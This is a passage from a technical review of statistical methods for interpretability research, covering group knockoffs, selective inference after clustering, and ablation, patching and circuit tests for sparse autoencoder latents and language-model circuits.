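Building fakes for whole groups solves the problem with near-copies, whose single-feature fakes are hard to tell from the originals. If two near-copies form a group that is uncorrelated with all the others, $S$ can equal $\Sigma$ within that group's block, so $\tilde X^\top X$ is zero there. The group's fakes are then uncorrelated with its originals, which makes a real effect much easier to see. The advantage shrinks when different groups are strongly correlated.

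The researcher then runs the group lasso on the real and fake groups together, lowering $\lambda$ from a high value. Each group's score $W$ is the value of $\lambda$ at which the group or its fake first enters the model, with a minus sign if the fake enters first. The knockoff+ threshold works as before and keeps the group FDR at or below the target. At a 10% target, it still selects at least ten groups or none.

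These fakes don't require the researcher to know the distribution of the latents, a requirement that was the main weakness of Enkhbayar's study. Instead, the guarantee assumes that the behaviour score is a linear function of the latents plus normal noise, and it requires at least as many prompts as latents. So a researcher would first have to cut down a dictionary of 32,768 latents, using a screen that ignores the behaviour.

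Reid and Tibshirani also adapted knockoffs to work with prototypes. When they chose prototypes separately among the real and fake features, the method detected very little. They instead choose prototypes on half of the data, build fakes of all the features in the other half, and then keep only the prototypes and their fakes. Building the fakes before discarding features matters because a discarded cluster member may be the one with the real effect.

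### What a group finding says about its members

Rejecting a group's null hypothesis means that at least one member matters. It doesn't identify which one, and the others may be irrelevant. Suppose a researcher reports 20 groups of ten latents. Two of the groups are false findings, and each of the other 18 contains only one relevant latent. Then 10% of the groups are false findings, but 182 of the 200 latents (91%) are irrelevant.

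The result for one member of a cluster also depends on which other features are in the model. Reid and Tibshirani analysed drug resistance in HIV, where four neighbouring mutations formed one cluster. An ordinary lasso kept three of them, and the interval for one, mutation 68, included zero. Their method chose mutation 67 as the prototype, and when they replaced it with 68, the interval for 68 ran from 0.057 to 0.092. The two intervals do not conflict, because the first is for the effect of 68 when its neighbours are also in the model and the second is for its effect when it stands in for them.

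Joint ablations have the same limit. If a researcher adds an irrelevant latent C to the redundant pair A and B, ablating all three still lowers the score by 1. To find out which members matter, the researcher can ablate the whole group and restore one latent at a time. Restoring A or B alone brings the score back to 1, while restoring C alone leaves it at 0.

### Groups that depend on the analyst

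Different methods can put the same latents in different groups. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) grouped latents with a correlation above 0.35 and found four clusters of 64, 36, 34 and 27. A second algorithm that needs no cut-off gave 94.3% of the latents the same label. This suggests that the clusters don't depend heavily on the cut-off, but both algorithms grouped latents by how they fire together, so grouping them by decoder direction might still give different clusters.

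The number of groups can also affect the width of the intervals. When Reid and Tibshirani analysed 195 strongly correlated DNA patterns, the intervals were wider with six clusters than with two.

This freedom becomes a statistical problem when the researcher sees the test results before settling on the groups. Merging two groups because neither was significant alone is a choice based on the behaviour, even if the similarity measure was not computed from it. Trying several cut-offs and reporting the best is also such a choice. If five groupings gave independent tests of a relation that does not exist, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 23% of the time.

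*Anatomy of Post-Training* avoids this by building its clusters from the SAE's training corpus before the main analysis and leaving them unchanged. A researcher comparing several groupings can either count every group in every grouping as a separate test, or choose one grouping using half of the prompts and test it on the other half.

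## Testing differences between clusters found in the same data

Suppose a researcher draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, splits them at zero, and compares the means of the two halves with a t-test. The positive half averages about 0.80 and the negative half about −0.80. The standard deviation within each half is about 0.60, so the difference of 1.60 has a standard error of about 0.12. The t-statistic is about 13 and the p-value is below $10^{-20}$, even though all the numbers came from one distribution.

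Clustering algorithms make the same kind of split. K-means, for example, assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until no assignment changes. With two centres, it would divide these 100 numbers at a point close to zero. In *Post-clustering difference testing*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. They drew 200 numbers from one normal distribution, formed two clusters and ran a t-test between them. Over 2,000 repetitions, the p-values were too small to be valid.

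When interpretability researchers cluster prompts by their activations and then list the latents that differ between clusters, the list can be long even if the prompts are all of one kind.

The error is large when the data contain no true clusters and nearly disappears when the clusters are far apart. Neufeld and colleagues clustered simulated data and put an ordinary 90% interval around the difference in one feature between two clusters. The interval contained the true difference in 37% of datasets with no true clusters, 86% with moderately distinct clusters and 91% with very distinct ones. K-means returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, so its output alone does not show how distinct the true clusters are, or whether there are any.

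### Why held-out data do not solve the problem

Held-out data solve most selection problems but usually not this one, because held-out examples have no cluster labels. The researcher has to assign them to clusters, usually from the same features that the test will compare. In the opening example, a researcher could use 50 of the numbers to learn that the cut is at zero and sort the other 50 by sign, but the t-statistic for those 50 would still be about 9.

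Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, showed that clustering one part of the data and testing on the rest can still give p-values that are far too small. They simulated 2,000 datasets, each from a single population. In each one, they ran k-means on a training set, gave each test point the most common label among its three nearest training points, and ran an ordinary test for a difference between clusters on the test points alone.

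The difference in the held-out numbers is real. Positive draws do exceed negative ones by 1.60 on average, and any new sample will confirm it. But that difference follows from the rule for assigning points to clusters, so it is no evidence that there are two types of point. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, distinguish three quantities that a comparison of clusters might be about:

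| Target | What the researcher compares | True difference in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The selected clusters | The underlying means of the particular examples in each cluster | 0 |
| A fixed assignment rule | The average among all examples that the rule would send to each cluster | 1.60 |
| Underlying types | The average among examples of each type | None, because there is only one type |

A test on held-out data evaluates the fixed rule, whereas a claim that there are two kinds of context is about types. The corrected tests below compare the selected clusters, and Bi and colleagues warn that a valid difference between those clusters does not automatically carry over to types.

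Testing a feature that the clustering did not use only partly solves the problem. If a second feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the one the researcher split at zero, its t-statistic will still be above 4. SAE latents are often much more strongly correlated than that.

### Sliding the clusters together

Gao, Bien and Witten developed a conditional test for hierarchical clustering. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from normal distributions, each with its own unknown mean and a shared, known covariance. The null hypothesis is that the average of these unknown means is the same in the clusters being compared.

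The test holds almost everything in the data fixed, including the shape of each cluster, the position of every other point and the direction of the line between the two centres. Only the distance $\phi$ between the centres can change. The researcher slides the two clusters along the line and finds the set $S$ of distances at which the algorithm would return the same two clusters. For $q$ independent features with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and clusters of $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples, the selective p-value is

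$$p=P\big(\phi\ge\phi_{\text{obs}}\;\big|\;\phi\in S\big),\qquad \phi\sim\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1{n_1}+\tfrac1{n_2}}\;\chi_q$$

where $\chi_q$ is the distribution of the length of a vector of $q$ independent standard normal numbers.

In the opening example, the distance is 1.60 and the scale factor is 0.2. Suppose the draws closest to zero are 0.025 and −0.025, a typical gap for 100 draws. If the distance between the centres shrinks by more than 0.05, those points cross zero and change clusters, so $S$ contains only distances above 1.55. The table compares this case with one in which each half starts 0.225 further from zero, widening the gap between them.

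| | Distance between centres | Points closest to zero | Smallest distance in $S$ | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One population | 1.60 | ±0.025 | 1.55 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.14 |
| Halves moved apart | 2.05 | ±0.25 | 1.55 | $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-10}$ |

The ordinary p-values are tiny in both cases. The selective p-value is small only when there is a gap between the clusters, because the clusters can then move somewhat closer together before any point changes cluster.

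The same property leaves the test with little power when a third cluster lies between the two being tested, because even clusters that are very far apart can then move only a little before the algorithm regroups the points. Hivert and colleagues address this by testing each pair of neighbouring clusters along the feature and combining the p-values. They also propose testing whether the feature's distribution has more than one peak, which comes closer to testing whether there are distinct types.

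Chen and Witten adapted the test to k-means. Many sequences of intermediate assignments, possibly exponentially many, can end in the same final clusters, so Chen and Witten condition on every assignment at every step. This extra conditioning reduces the test's power. The set $S$ then comes from quadratic inequalities in $\phi$. In one of their examples, with 30 points in three true groups, the observed distance was 4.37, and the algorithm made the same assignments at every step for any distance above 3.59.

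### Testing one feature at a time

A researcher who has clustered prompts usually wants to know which latents differ between clusters, not just whether the cluster centres differ. A 2025 test by Yiqun Chen and Lucy Gao applies the same approach to a single feature. Neufeld and colleagues compared it with data thinning, which gives every example one copy of its values for clustering and an independent copy for testing. Thinning avoids the problem with held-out examples because each example keeps its label. If a researcher thins the 100 numbers in the opening example and splits the first copies at zero, the two groups' averages in the second copies differ only by chance.

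The comparison used counts of gene activity in blood cells. One dataset contained 1,000 cells of a single type and 1,000 genes that were not expected to vary much between them. The other had 1,999 cells of two types and the 1,000 most variable genes. In the second dataset, all the methods recovered the two types almost perfectly and found many genes that differed:

| Method | Genes with p below 0.01 | Of these, also found by the ordinary test |
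|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 800 | 800 |
| Thinning, Poisson counts | 714 | 703 |
| Thinning, negative binomial counts | 693 | 682 |
| Data fission | 644 | 570 |
| Conditional test for single features | 686 | 633 |

The dataset with one cell type was harder. The ordinary p-values were the furthest from valid, but the thinned ones were also too small, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distributions. The conditional test gave nearly valid p-values, although the transformed counts were clearly not normal. But it did much worse after small changes in how Neufeld and colleagues built this dataset, and its results also depended on the random seed that set the starting centres for k-means.

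Another way to gain power is to add randomness to the clustering algorithm. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, do not always merge the two closest groups. If $d(M)$ is the distance between the groups that merge $M$ would join, they choose each possible merge with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-d(M)/\tau\big)$$

where a small $\tau$ gives nearly the usual result. Because they know these probabilities, they can compute a valid p-value for every merge without working out $S$, whichever definition of distance the algorithm uses. Their null hypothesis is that all the points in the two merged groups share one mean. They also use the p-values to choose the number of clusters, with a limit on the chance of choosing too many. On 30 points from two groups, 100 runs most often gave two clusters. The method does not require a known noise variance,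 but it assumes that the noise is independent across features and equally large in each.

### When the covariance is unknown

The tests by Gao, Bien and Witten and by Chen and Witten need the covariance of the noise, which is hard to estimate from the clustered data. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) examines two estimates. One is based on the spread within clusters and is too small, because k-means chooses clusters that make that spread small. The same effect appears in the opening example, where the estimate was 0.60 and the true value was 1. With this estimate, Chen and Witten's test rejected 16.1% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level.

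If the researcher instead measures the spread of all the data around the overall mean, any real gap between clusters counts as noise. The test still limits false positives, but it misses more real differences. In a simulation with well-separated groups, it detected 18% of the true differences, compared with 78% when it used the true covariance.

Chen and Gao's new test avoids estimating the covariance. The researcher takes all the examples in the two clusters, subtracts their common mean, and factors the resulting matrix as

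$$Z=QH$$

Here $H$ contains the covariance of these examples, and $Q$ is the pattern that remains after removing it. In the opening example, $H$ is the spread of the 100 numbers, up to a constant factor, and $Q$ is the pattern of their standardised values. If all the examples share one mean, every possible $Q$ is equally likely, whatever the true covariance is.

The researcher therefore holds $H$ and all the other examples fixed, tries many alternative patterns $Q$, reruns the clustering on each, and keeps those that give the same two clusters. The p-value is the share of those patterns for which the clusters are at least as far apart as in the real data, as measured by Hotelling's $T^2$, the multivariate version of the squared t-statistic.

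Patterns chosen at random almost never reproduce the clusters, so Chen and Gao start from the observed pattern, rotate it in small random steps, and reject any step that changes the clusters. They place the observed data at a random position in the resulting chain. This makes the p-value exact for a chain of any length, though a longer chain gives more power.

In the simulation with well-separated groups, this test detected 99% of the differences and rejected 5.7% of 900 true null hypotheses at the 5% level. It did better than the test with the true covariance because it conditions only on the final clusters, not on every step of k-means. It also works with any clustering algorithm that always gives the same result on the same data. On 72 blood and bone-marrow samples from leukaemia patients, k-means found one cluster of myeloid leukaemia and two made up mostly of B-cell leukaemia. The ordinary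 test found differences between all three pairs of clusters. The new test found that the myeloid cluster differed from the other two ($p=0.005$ and $0.015$) but found no significant difference between the two B-cell clusters ($p=0.32$).

The null hypothesis is stricter than in the earlier tests because it requires every example in both clusters to share one mean. The two clusters must also contain at least two more examples than there are features. Researchers have to choose the pair of clusters in advance or test every pair, because picking the pair that looks most separated is another selection.

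### Clusters in a network's latent space

Researchers often compress data with a neural network before clustering. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for this case. An encoder turns each example's measurements into a shorter vector in the latent space, k-means clusters these vectors, and the researcher tests which of the original measurements differ between clusters. The test assumes that the measurements are normally distributed with known covariance.

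Let $z$ be the difference between clusters A and B in the average of one measurement. As in the earlier tests, the researcher holds fixed everything in the data that is independent of $z$. The possible datasets then lie on a line

$$X(z)=a+bz$$

If the clusters are the same size and the measurements are independent and equally noisy, raising $z$ by 1 adds 0.5 to the measurement being tested for every example in A and subtracts 0.5 for every example in B. If the noise is correlated, the other measurements change too. The task is to find every value of $z$ for which the encoder and k-means would return the observed clusters.

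1. As in the tests for saliency maps, the encoder is linear as long as the same neurons stay active. The range of $z$ over which they do is an activation region, and within it the encoded vector of example $i$ is $\zeta_i(z)=\tilde a_i+\tilde b_i z$.

2. Within a region, each k-means centre is an average of encoded vectors, so it also changes linearly with $z$. Example $i$ stays with its centre $m$ instead of moving to another centre $m'$ if

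$$\lVert \zeta_i(z)-m(z)\rVert^2\le\lVert \zeta_i(z)-m'(z)\rVert^2$$

Both sides of this condition are quadratic in $z$, so the quadratic formula gives the values of $z$ at which the example would switch clusters. There is one such condition for every example, every rival centre and every round of k-means.

3. The overlap of these conditions with the activation region is an interval around the current $z$. Within it, the encoder and k-means go through exactly the same steps.

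4. The search then moves just past the end of the interval, reruns the encoder and k-means, and computes the next interval. It covers every value of $z$ that has a non-negligible probability.

5. Mizui and colleagues join all the intervals that end in the observed clusters, including those where k-means reached them by a different route. The p-value comes from the normal distribution of $z$ restricted to these intervals.

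Joining the intervals can greatly increase power. Suppose $z$ has a standard error of 1 and an observed value of 2.5, and the interval around it runs from 2.4 to 2.6. The p-value computed from that interval alone is 0.44. If k-means produces the same clusters for every $z$ above 0.5, joining the intervals lowers the p-value to 0.02.

Mizui and colleagues measured error rates on data without any clusters, with 100 to 500 examples, 250 to 1,000 measurements and 10,000 repetitions per setting. The ordinary test's error rate exceeded 5% in every setting, while their test's did not. Their test's error rate also stayed near 5% when they estimated the noise variance, but it sometimes rose above 5% when the noise was not normal.

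In simulations measuring power, with three true clusters at increasing distances, joined intervals always detected more differences than a single interval. They also detected more than a Bonferroni correction for every possible assignment of the examples to clusters. That correction is a very weak baseline because, with 200 examples and three clusters, it multiplies each p-value by $3^{200}$, or about $10^{95}$.

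They then applied the test to gene activity in neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. They trained the encoder on some of the tumour samples and clustered 100 others. One analysis used only low-risk patients, and the other used both high-risk and low-risk patients. The table shows how many of 100 genes differed at the 5% level between each pair of clusters, or the range across pairs when there were four clusters.

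| Patients | Clusters | Ordinary test | Single interval | Joined intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2 | 31 | 3 | 22 |
| Low risk | 3 | 34, 17, 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Low risk | 4 | 10 to 37 | 0 | 0 to 6 |
| Mixed | 2 | 47 | 26 | 47 |
| Mixed | 3 | 58, 53, 34 | 3, 2, 1 | 24, 24, 10 |
| Mixed | 4 | 27 to 49 | 1 to 9 | 7 to 28 |

These counts are not corrected for testing 100 genes, so about five per pair would be expected even if no gene differed. The results for low-risk patients with three or four clusters are therefore no evidence of a difference. The 22 genes found with two clusters are well above five, which may reflect real differences between the tumours, for example because some samples contained more normal tissue, or data too far from a normal distribution for the test. In the mixed group, the two clusters partly matched the clinical categories, with 73% high-risk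 patients in one and 79% low-risk patients in the other. Correcting for selection did not change the number of genes in this group.

Results on blood cells were similar. Mizui and colleagues split 1,500 cells of a single type into three clusters and tested 1,000 genes for differences between each pair of clusters. The ordinary test found differences in 426 to 717 genes, depending on the pair, while the test with joined intervals found them in 34 to 99. About 50 would be expected by chance.

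The encoder has to be fixed before the analysis, which in practice means training it on other data. If its training set included the tested examples, a change in $z$ would also change the encoder's weights, and the calculation would no longer describe the whole procedure.

### Contexts clustered into behaviours

Marks and colleagues, who introduced sparse feature circuits, studied some behaviours that they had picked themselves. They also grouped contexts automatically by the model's internal activity on them and computed a circuit for each group, which gave thousands of circuits. Showing that each group is a distinct behaviour requires different evidence from showing that the latents in its circuit drive that behaviour.

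Comparing the latents' activations between groups supports neither claim, because the groups come from the model's internal activity. New contexts do not help, since the researcher would have to assign them to groups using the same internal activity.

A valid estimate of how much a latent matters within a group requires a fixed rule for assigning contexts, new contexts to apply it to, and a measurement of how much ablating the latent lowers the behaviour score on those contexts. An ordinary confidence interval for the average effect is then correct for contexts that the rule assigns to the group. But if the rule uses attributions, it groups together contexts with a large attribution for the latent. The latent will then tend to have a larger effect in that group than in others, so this difference is not further evidence that the group is a distinct behaviour.

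A researcher can also test whether the groups are related to something that wasn't used to form them, such as whether a context comes from code or a novel. A permutation test that shuffles the code and novel labels among whole documents is valid. A small p-value would show that the model's internal activity differs between code and novels, but not that the groups are separate behaviours, because the activity could vary smoothly and the grouping could divide it at arbitrary points.

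Whether two groups are really distinct is the question that the conditional tests come closest to answering. Their assumptions fit language models poorly in several ways:

- SAE latents are far from normal. With 50 active latents out of 32,768, 99.8% of the values are exactly zero. Chen and Gao tried their test on normal data with 5% of the values replaced by zeros, and it rejected up to 7.4% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level. That says little about data that are almost entirely zeros.
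- The covariance is large and hard to estimate. For Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional activations it has 131,328 separate entries. Researchers can collect millions of activations, but the covariance of a mixed set of contexts includes the differences between behaviours, which makes the test weak. Estimating the noise within one behaviour would take a set of contexts already known to share that behaviour.
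- Contexts from the same document are related, while the tests assume independent examples.
- The unknown-covariance test needs at least 514 contexts in the two groups for activations of this size, unless the researcher reduces the dimensions first. Chen and Gao's version also reruns the clustering 10,000 times. If clustering a large corpus takes one minute, a single comparison takes a week.

Raw activations are a better candidate than latents because they are not mostly zeros, and the method of Mizui and colleagues could be used to test them for differences between clusters of latents. An SAE trained on other text is a fixed encoder made of linear steps and a function that sets negative values to zero. A researcher could therefore assume that the raw activations are normal, cluster the SAE's latents with k-means, and use the line search to account for both the encoding and the clustering.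 The test could compare entries of the activation, or a latent's input before negative values are set to zero, since that input is a weighted sum of the entries, but it could not directly compare the latents' final values. It also would not cover groups based on gradients, because these depend on the attention layers, which are not piecewise linear.

The closest application in these papers is to text embeddings. Chen and Gao took 100 patient reviews each of drugs for birth control, depression and acne. They reduced the 384-dimensional embeddings to 20 dimensions using other reviews, then ran k-means with three clusters. The clusters closely matched the three conditions, and their test found a difference between every pair of clusters, with p-values of 0.005 or less. They then split 75 negative reviews of birth control into two clusters. The ordinary test gave a p-value of about $10^{-13}$,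 while theirs gave 0.14. This is encouraging, but one dataset without clear groups cannot establish an error rate for text. The three conditions are also much easier to tell apart than two related behaviours of a language model.

Researchers can check their procedure by running it on contexts that should all show one behaviour, such as sentences that differ only in their nouns. The number of latents that appear to separate the resulting clusters indicates how many false findings to expect. Bi and colleagues describe ClusterDE, a method from genetics that does this with artificial data. It simulates a single population resembling the real data, runs the whole analysis on it, and uses the resulting discoveries to calibrate the real ones. The calibration is only as good as the simulation, so an artificial population of latents would need realistic zeros and correlations.

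The conditional tests do not correct for looking at the clusters before choosing the number of groups or which contrast to report. Bi and colleagues point out that this kind of selection can remain even when the final test uses an independent sample.

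## Testing the selected features by intervention

A valid p-value for an association between a latent and a behaviour does not establish that the network uses the latent. To test whether it does, researchers change the latent during a run and measure the behaviour score again. The result depends on the value they substitute, the size of the edit and the other edits they compare it with.

### Necessity and sufficiency

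Ablating a feature tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, while steering tests whether adding it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Restoring also tests sufficiency, by starting from a run in which the behaviour fails and putting back only that feature's original value.

A feature can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose latents A and B each have the value 1 when active:

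| Behaviour score | Both active | A ablated | Only A restored | Conclusion about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(z_A,z_B)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | necessary but not sufficient |
| $\min(1,\,z_A+z_B)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | sufficient but not necessary |

The lower row shows the redundant pair, which only a joint ablation detects. Successful steering shows that the feature can produce the behaviour, but the network may normally produce it in another way.

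### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation replaces a latent's value with zero, the latent's average, or its value on a randomly chosen other prompt (resampled ablation). Suppose a latent has the value 4 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half, and the behaviour score equals that value.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Average change in score | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
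| Zero | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled | 4 or 6, at random | 0 | 1 |

Zero-ablation measures everything the latent contributes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. The other two methods measure only what the latent's variation between prompts contributes, so they are useful for studying why the model treats two prompts differently.

Testing only one edit size can also mislead. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a latent in their neutrino model whose average activation rose with the brightness of an event. Setting it to zero increased the error in the model's estimate of the particle's direction by 15.0° on bright events and 10.9° on dim ones. Raising it above its natural value also increased the error, which was lowest when they left the latent unchanged. They concluded that the latent helps keep the activation in its normal range and that the model does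 not use it as a measure of brightness. Setting the latent to zero, without the other edits, could have suggested that the model uses brightness to estimate direction.

### Matched controls

Removing almost any active latent changes the output a little, so an ablation experiment needs control latents for comparison. The controls should have a similar firing rate, because a latent that fires more often changes more prompts. Ablating them should also produce edits of similar norm, because larger edits usually do more damage.

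*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a study with such controls. The researchers trained SAEs on two Pythia models at two layers each, using 60% of the data. On another 20% they labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when it fired, and kept the 150 latents with the strongest over-representation from each SAE. They used the last 20% for ablation. For each latent $f$ and its token $C$ they computed

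$$S_f=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in the model's prediction loss at positions where the next token is $C$, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase elsewhere. A latent passed if $S_f$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. Each latent had three controls from the same layer with similar firing rates and activation sizes but different tokens.

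Of the 600 selected latents, 191 had too few occurrences of their token in the last part of the data and 4 had no suitable control, which left 405. Ablation supported 45% of these (95% interval 29% to 58%), compared with 0.5% of the controls. Chance cannot explain this result, since only about ten of 405 irrelevant latents would pass a threshold of 1.96. The label is therefore informative about a latent's effect, but more than half of the labelled latents did not pass.

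Some of those failures may be due to the test rather than the latents. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers also ablated directions taken from the gradient of the token's logit, which should affect the token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, and 40% of the selected latents passed. In the larger model, ablating the gradient directions often had the wrong relative effect, so failures there are harder to interpret. The result also depended on the intervention. When the researchers activated latents where they were normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

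### Interventions do not cure double dipping

An intervention rules out the possibility that a latent merely accompanies the cause of the behaviour, but it does not remove the bias from choosing the best of many candidates. Enkhbayar similarly argues that causal interventions provide evidence of a feature's importance but leave the multiple testing problem unsolved.

Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 latents on the same 100 prompts, and each ablation has a true average effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. If the effects are independent across latents, the latent with the largest measured average will show an effect of about 0.32, but its expected effect on new prompts is zero.

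Selecting latents by attribution and then ablating them on the same prompts has the same problem. Attribution estimates the effect of ablating a latent on each prompt, so the ranking favours latents that happen to have large effects on those prompts. The ablation then measures the same chance effects. Selecting on one set of prompts and intervening on another avoids this, though the researcher still has to correct for the number of latents tested in the second stage.

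### A protocol with separate stages

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used different events to select, confirm and intervene on latents, and fixed the criteria before each evaluation. Their SAE had 1,024 latents. They looked for latents that distinguished clean events from events dominated by weak signals that are more prone to noise. The protocol had three stages:

1. **Association.** They ranked latents by how well each one separated the two kinds of event. The main candidates needed an AUC of at least 0.75.
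2. **Selectivity.** They recomputed the AUC on pairs of events matched on up to five other properties, such as total light and the number of light pulses. A latent that only tracked one of those properties would lose its advantage here. They then checked the survivors on new events without changing any thresholds.
3. **Causal relevance.** They removed each latent on a third set of events and compared the effect with those of 20 latents with similar firing rates. To count as causal, an effect had to exceed a fixed minimum size and lie at least two standard deviations from the controls' average.

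They applied the third stage to two small networks, called heads, that take the same activation as input. One estimates the particle's direction, and the other predicts how wrong that estimate is.

| Stage | Latents remaining |
|---|---|
| Top-ranked candidates listed | 13 |
| Passed the matched comparisons | 3 |
| Causal for the direction estimate | 0 |
| Causal for the predicted error | 2 |

The third latent does not appear in the last row because the researchers removed it only together with a stronger one in the error head test. Of the other ten candidates, they rejected nine and set aside the brightness latent from the dose test.

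Removing the strongest latent, which fires on bright, clean events, changed the direction error by 0.03°, about the same as removing matched controls (0.02°). Replacing the whole activation with its average changed the predicted direction by 56°. In the head that predicts the error, removing the same latent raised the prediction by about 36% (measured as one plus the error in degrees). Both effects of removing the latent held in all four SAEs trained with different seeds. A claim that a latent drives a behaviour should therefore specify which output the latent affects.

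The evidence for the latent that fires on noisy events is weaker, because it met the causal criteria for the error head in only one of the three SAEs that had a similar latent. The comparison also used only 20 controls. Even if a latent has a larger effect than all 20, a ranking test can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 4.8%, which is too large to survive a correction for many latents.

The order of the stages also limits which latents the protocol can find. A researcher who intervened only on latents that passed the first two stages would have missed the brightness latent, which failed the selectivity test but had the largest single-latent effect on the direction estimate.

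### Latents that match a feature but never fire

The true features of real networks are unknown, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into eight numbers and then rebuilds them. After training, the model represented 22 of the features well. Bal trained two SAEs of 128 latents on the eight numbers. One kept four latents active at a time and reconstructed the features well. The other was deliberately poor and kept 13 active.

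A common way to evaluate a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to match each true feature to the closest decoder direction and count the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90. Bal presented each feature alone 500 times and checked whether the matched latent ever fired. Bal later retrained and retested the SAEs with software settings that gave reproducible results.

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
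|---|---|---|
| First run: matched latents that never fired | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Second run: features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: recovered features whose latent never fired | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

Bal reports that up to 77% of recovered features were causally inert, meaning that ablating the matched latent had no effect. That figure is 17 of 22 matches in the first run, and most of those 17 fell below the 0.90 standard for recovery. The second run's rates of 9% and 17% are better estimates for features that met the standard. They come from one training run of one small model, so they are weak evidence of the rate in a language model.

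The inert matches in the good SAE arose because the toy model had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. Feature 1 pointed the same way as latent 78, while feature 8 pointed almost exactly the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.9997. The usual measure ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counted both features as recovered. But latents cannot be negative, so latent 78 fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8.

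Ablating latent 78 therefore had no effect on feature 8, but steering it with a negative value raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. A detector built on the latent would miss feature 8 completely, but the direction is still useful for steering, so "inert" is a misleading word for such cases. Bal recommends checking whether a latent fires when its feature is present before trying any interventions. This check takes only one pass through the encoder.

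Bal also tested 83 hand-written concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2. Seven matched a latent at a lower cosine threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. That is 14%, but with only seven cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 58%.

### The subspace patching illusion

Patching can also produce an effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching along a single direction. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

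$$h_B'=h_B+\big(v\cdot(h_A-h_B)\big)\,v$$

Suppose the first entry of the activation is 1 for prompts about Paris and −1 for prompts about Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second entry is 0 on every prompt, and the behaviour score equals that entry. The score is therefore always 0, so neither entry explains any difference in score between the prompts.

The direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has a component along each entry. Patching along $v$ from the Paris prompt, $h_A=(1,0)$, into the Rome prompt, $h_B=(-1,0)$, adds the projection of their difference $(2,0)$ on $v$, which is $(1,1)$. The patched activation is $(0,1)$, and the score rises from 0 to 1. The difference in the first entry, which the model does not use, determined the size of the edit, and the edit then activated the second entry, which is dormant on natural prompts. A researcher would wrongly conclude from the higher score that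 $v$ carries the information about the city that the model uses.

Patching the whole activation would have given $(1,0)$ and left the score at 0. If patching one direction has an effect but patching the whole activation does not, the effect may therefore be an illusion, although opposing effects that cancel can produce the same pattern. The researcher can also check whether the part of the direction that affects the output varies across natural prompts. The risk is greatest for directions found by searching for a large patching effect, because the search will favour a direction like $v$ over one that does nothing. The illusion also occurs when patching subspaces with several dimensions.

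### Testing circuits

To test claims about a whole circuit, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They represent a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and MLPs, and replace the signals on all other connections with values from a similar prompt.

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher. Shi and colleagues allowed the probability to lie between 40% and 60%.
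- **Independence:** after they remove the circuit, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit changes the score more than removing a connection that they had added at random. A Bonferroni correction accounts for testing many connections.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
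| Two circuits built by hand into small models | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Naming the indirect object, in GPT-2 | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 | fail | fail | fail |

In the indirect object task, the model has to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary".

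The equivalence and independence tests start by assuming that the circuit is ideal, so a pass only means that the data did not contradict that assumption. With few prompts, bad circuits can pass. If the model beats a circuit on 70% of prompts, an equivalence test at the 5% level will pass the circuit about nine times in ten with 20 prompts, but will almost always reject it with 1,000. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real defect.

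Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits, which failed all the ideal tests, matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections. Both were also larger than necessary. The team could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit, and about 20% in the indirect object circuit, with little loss.

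In their removal test on these two circuits, replacing the signals in the whole model surprisingly did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from similar prompts but not when they were zeros, so the amount of damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

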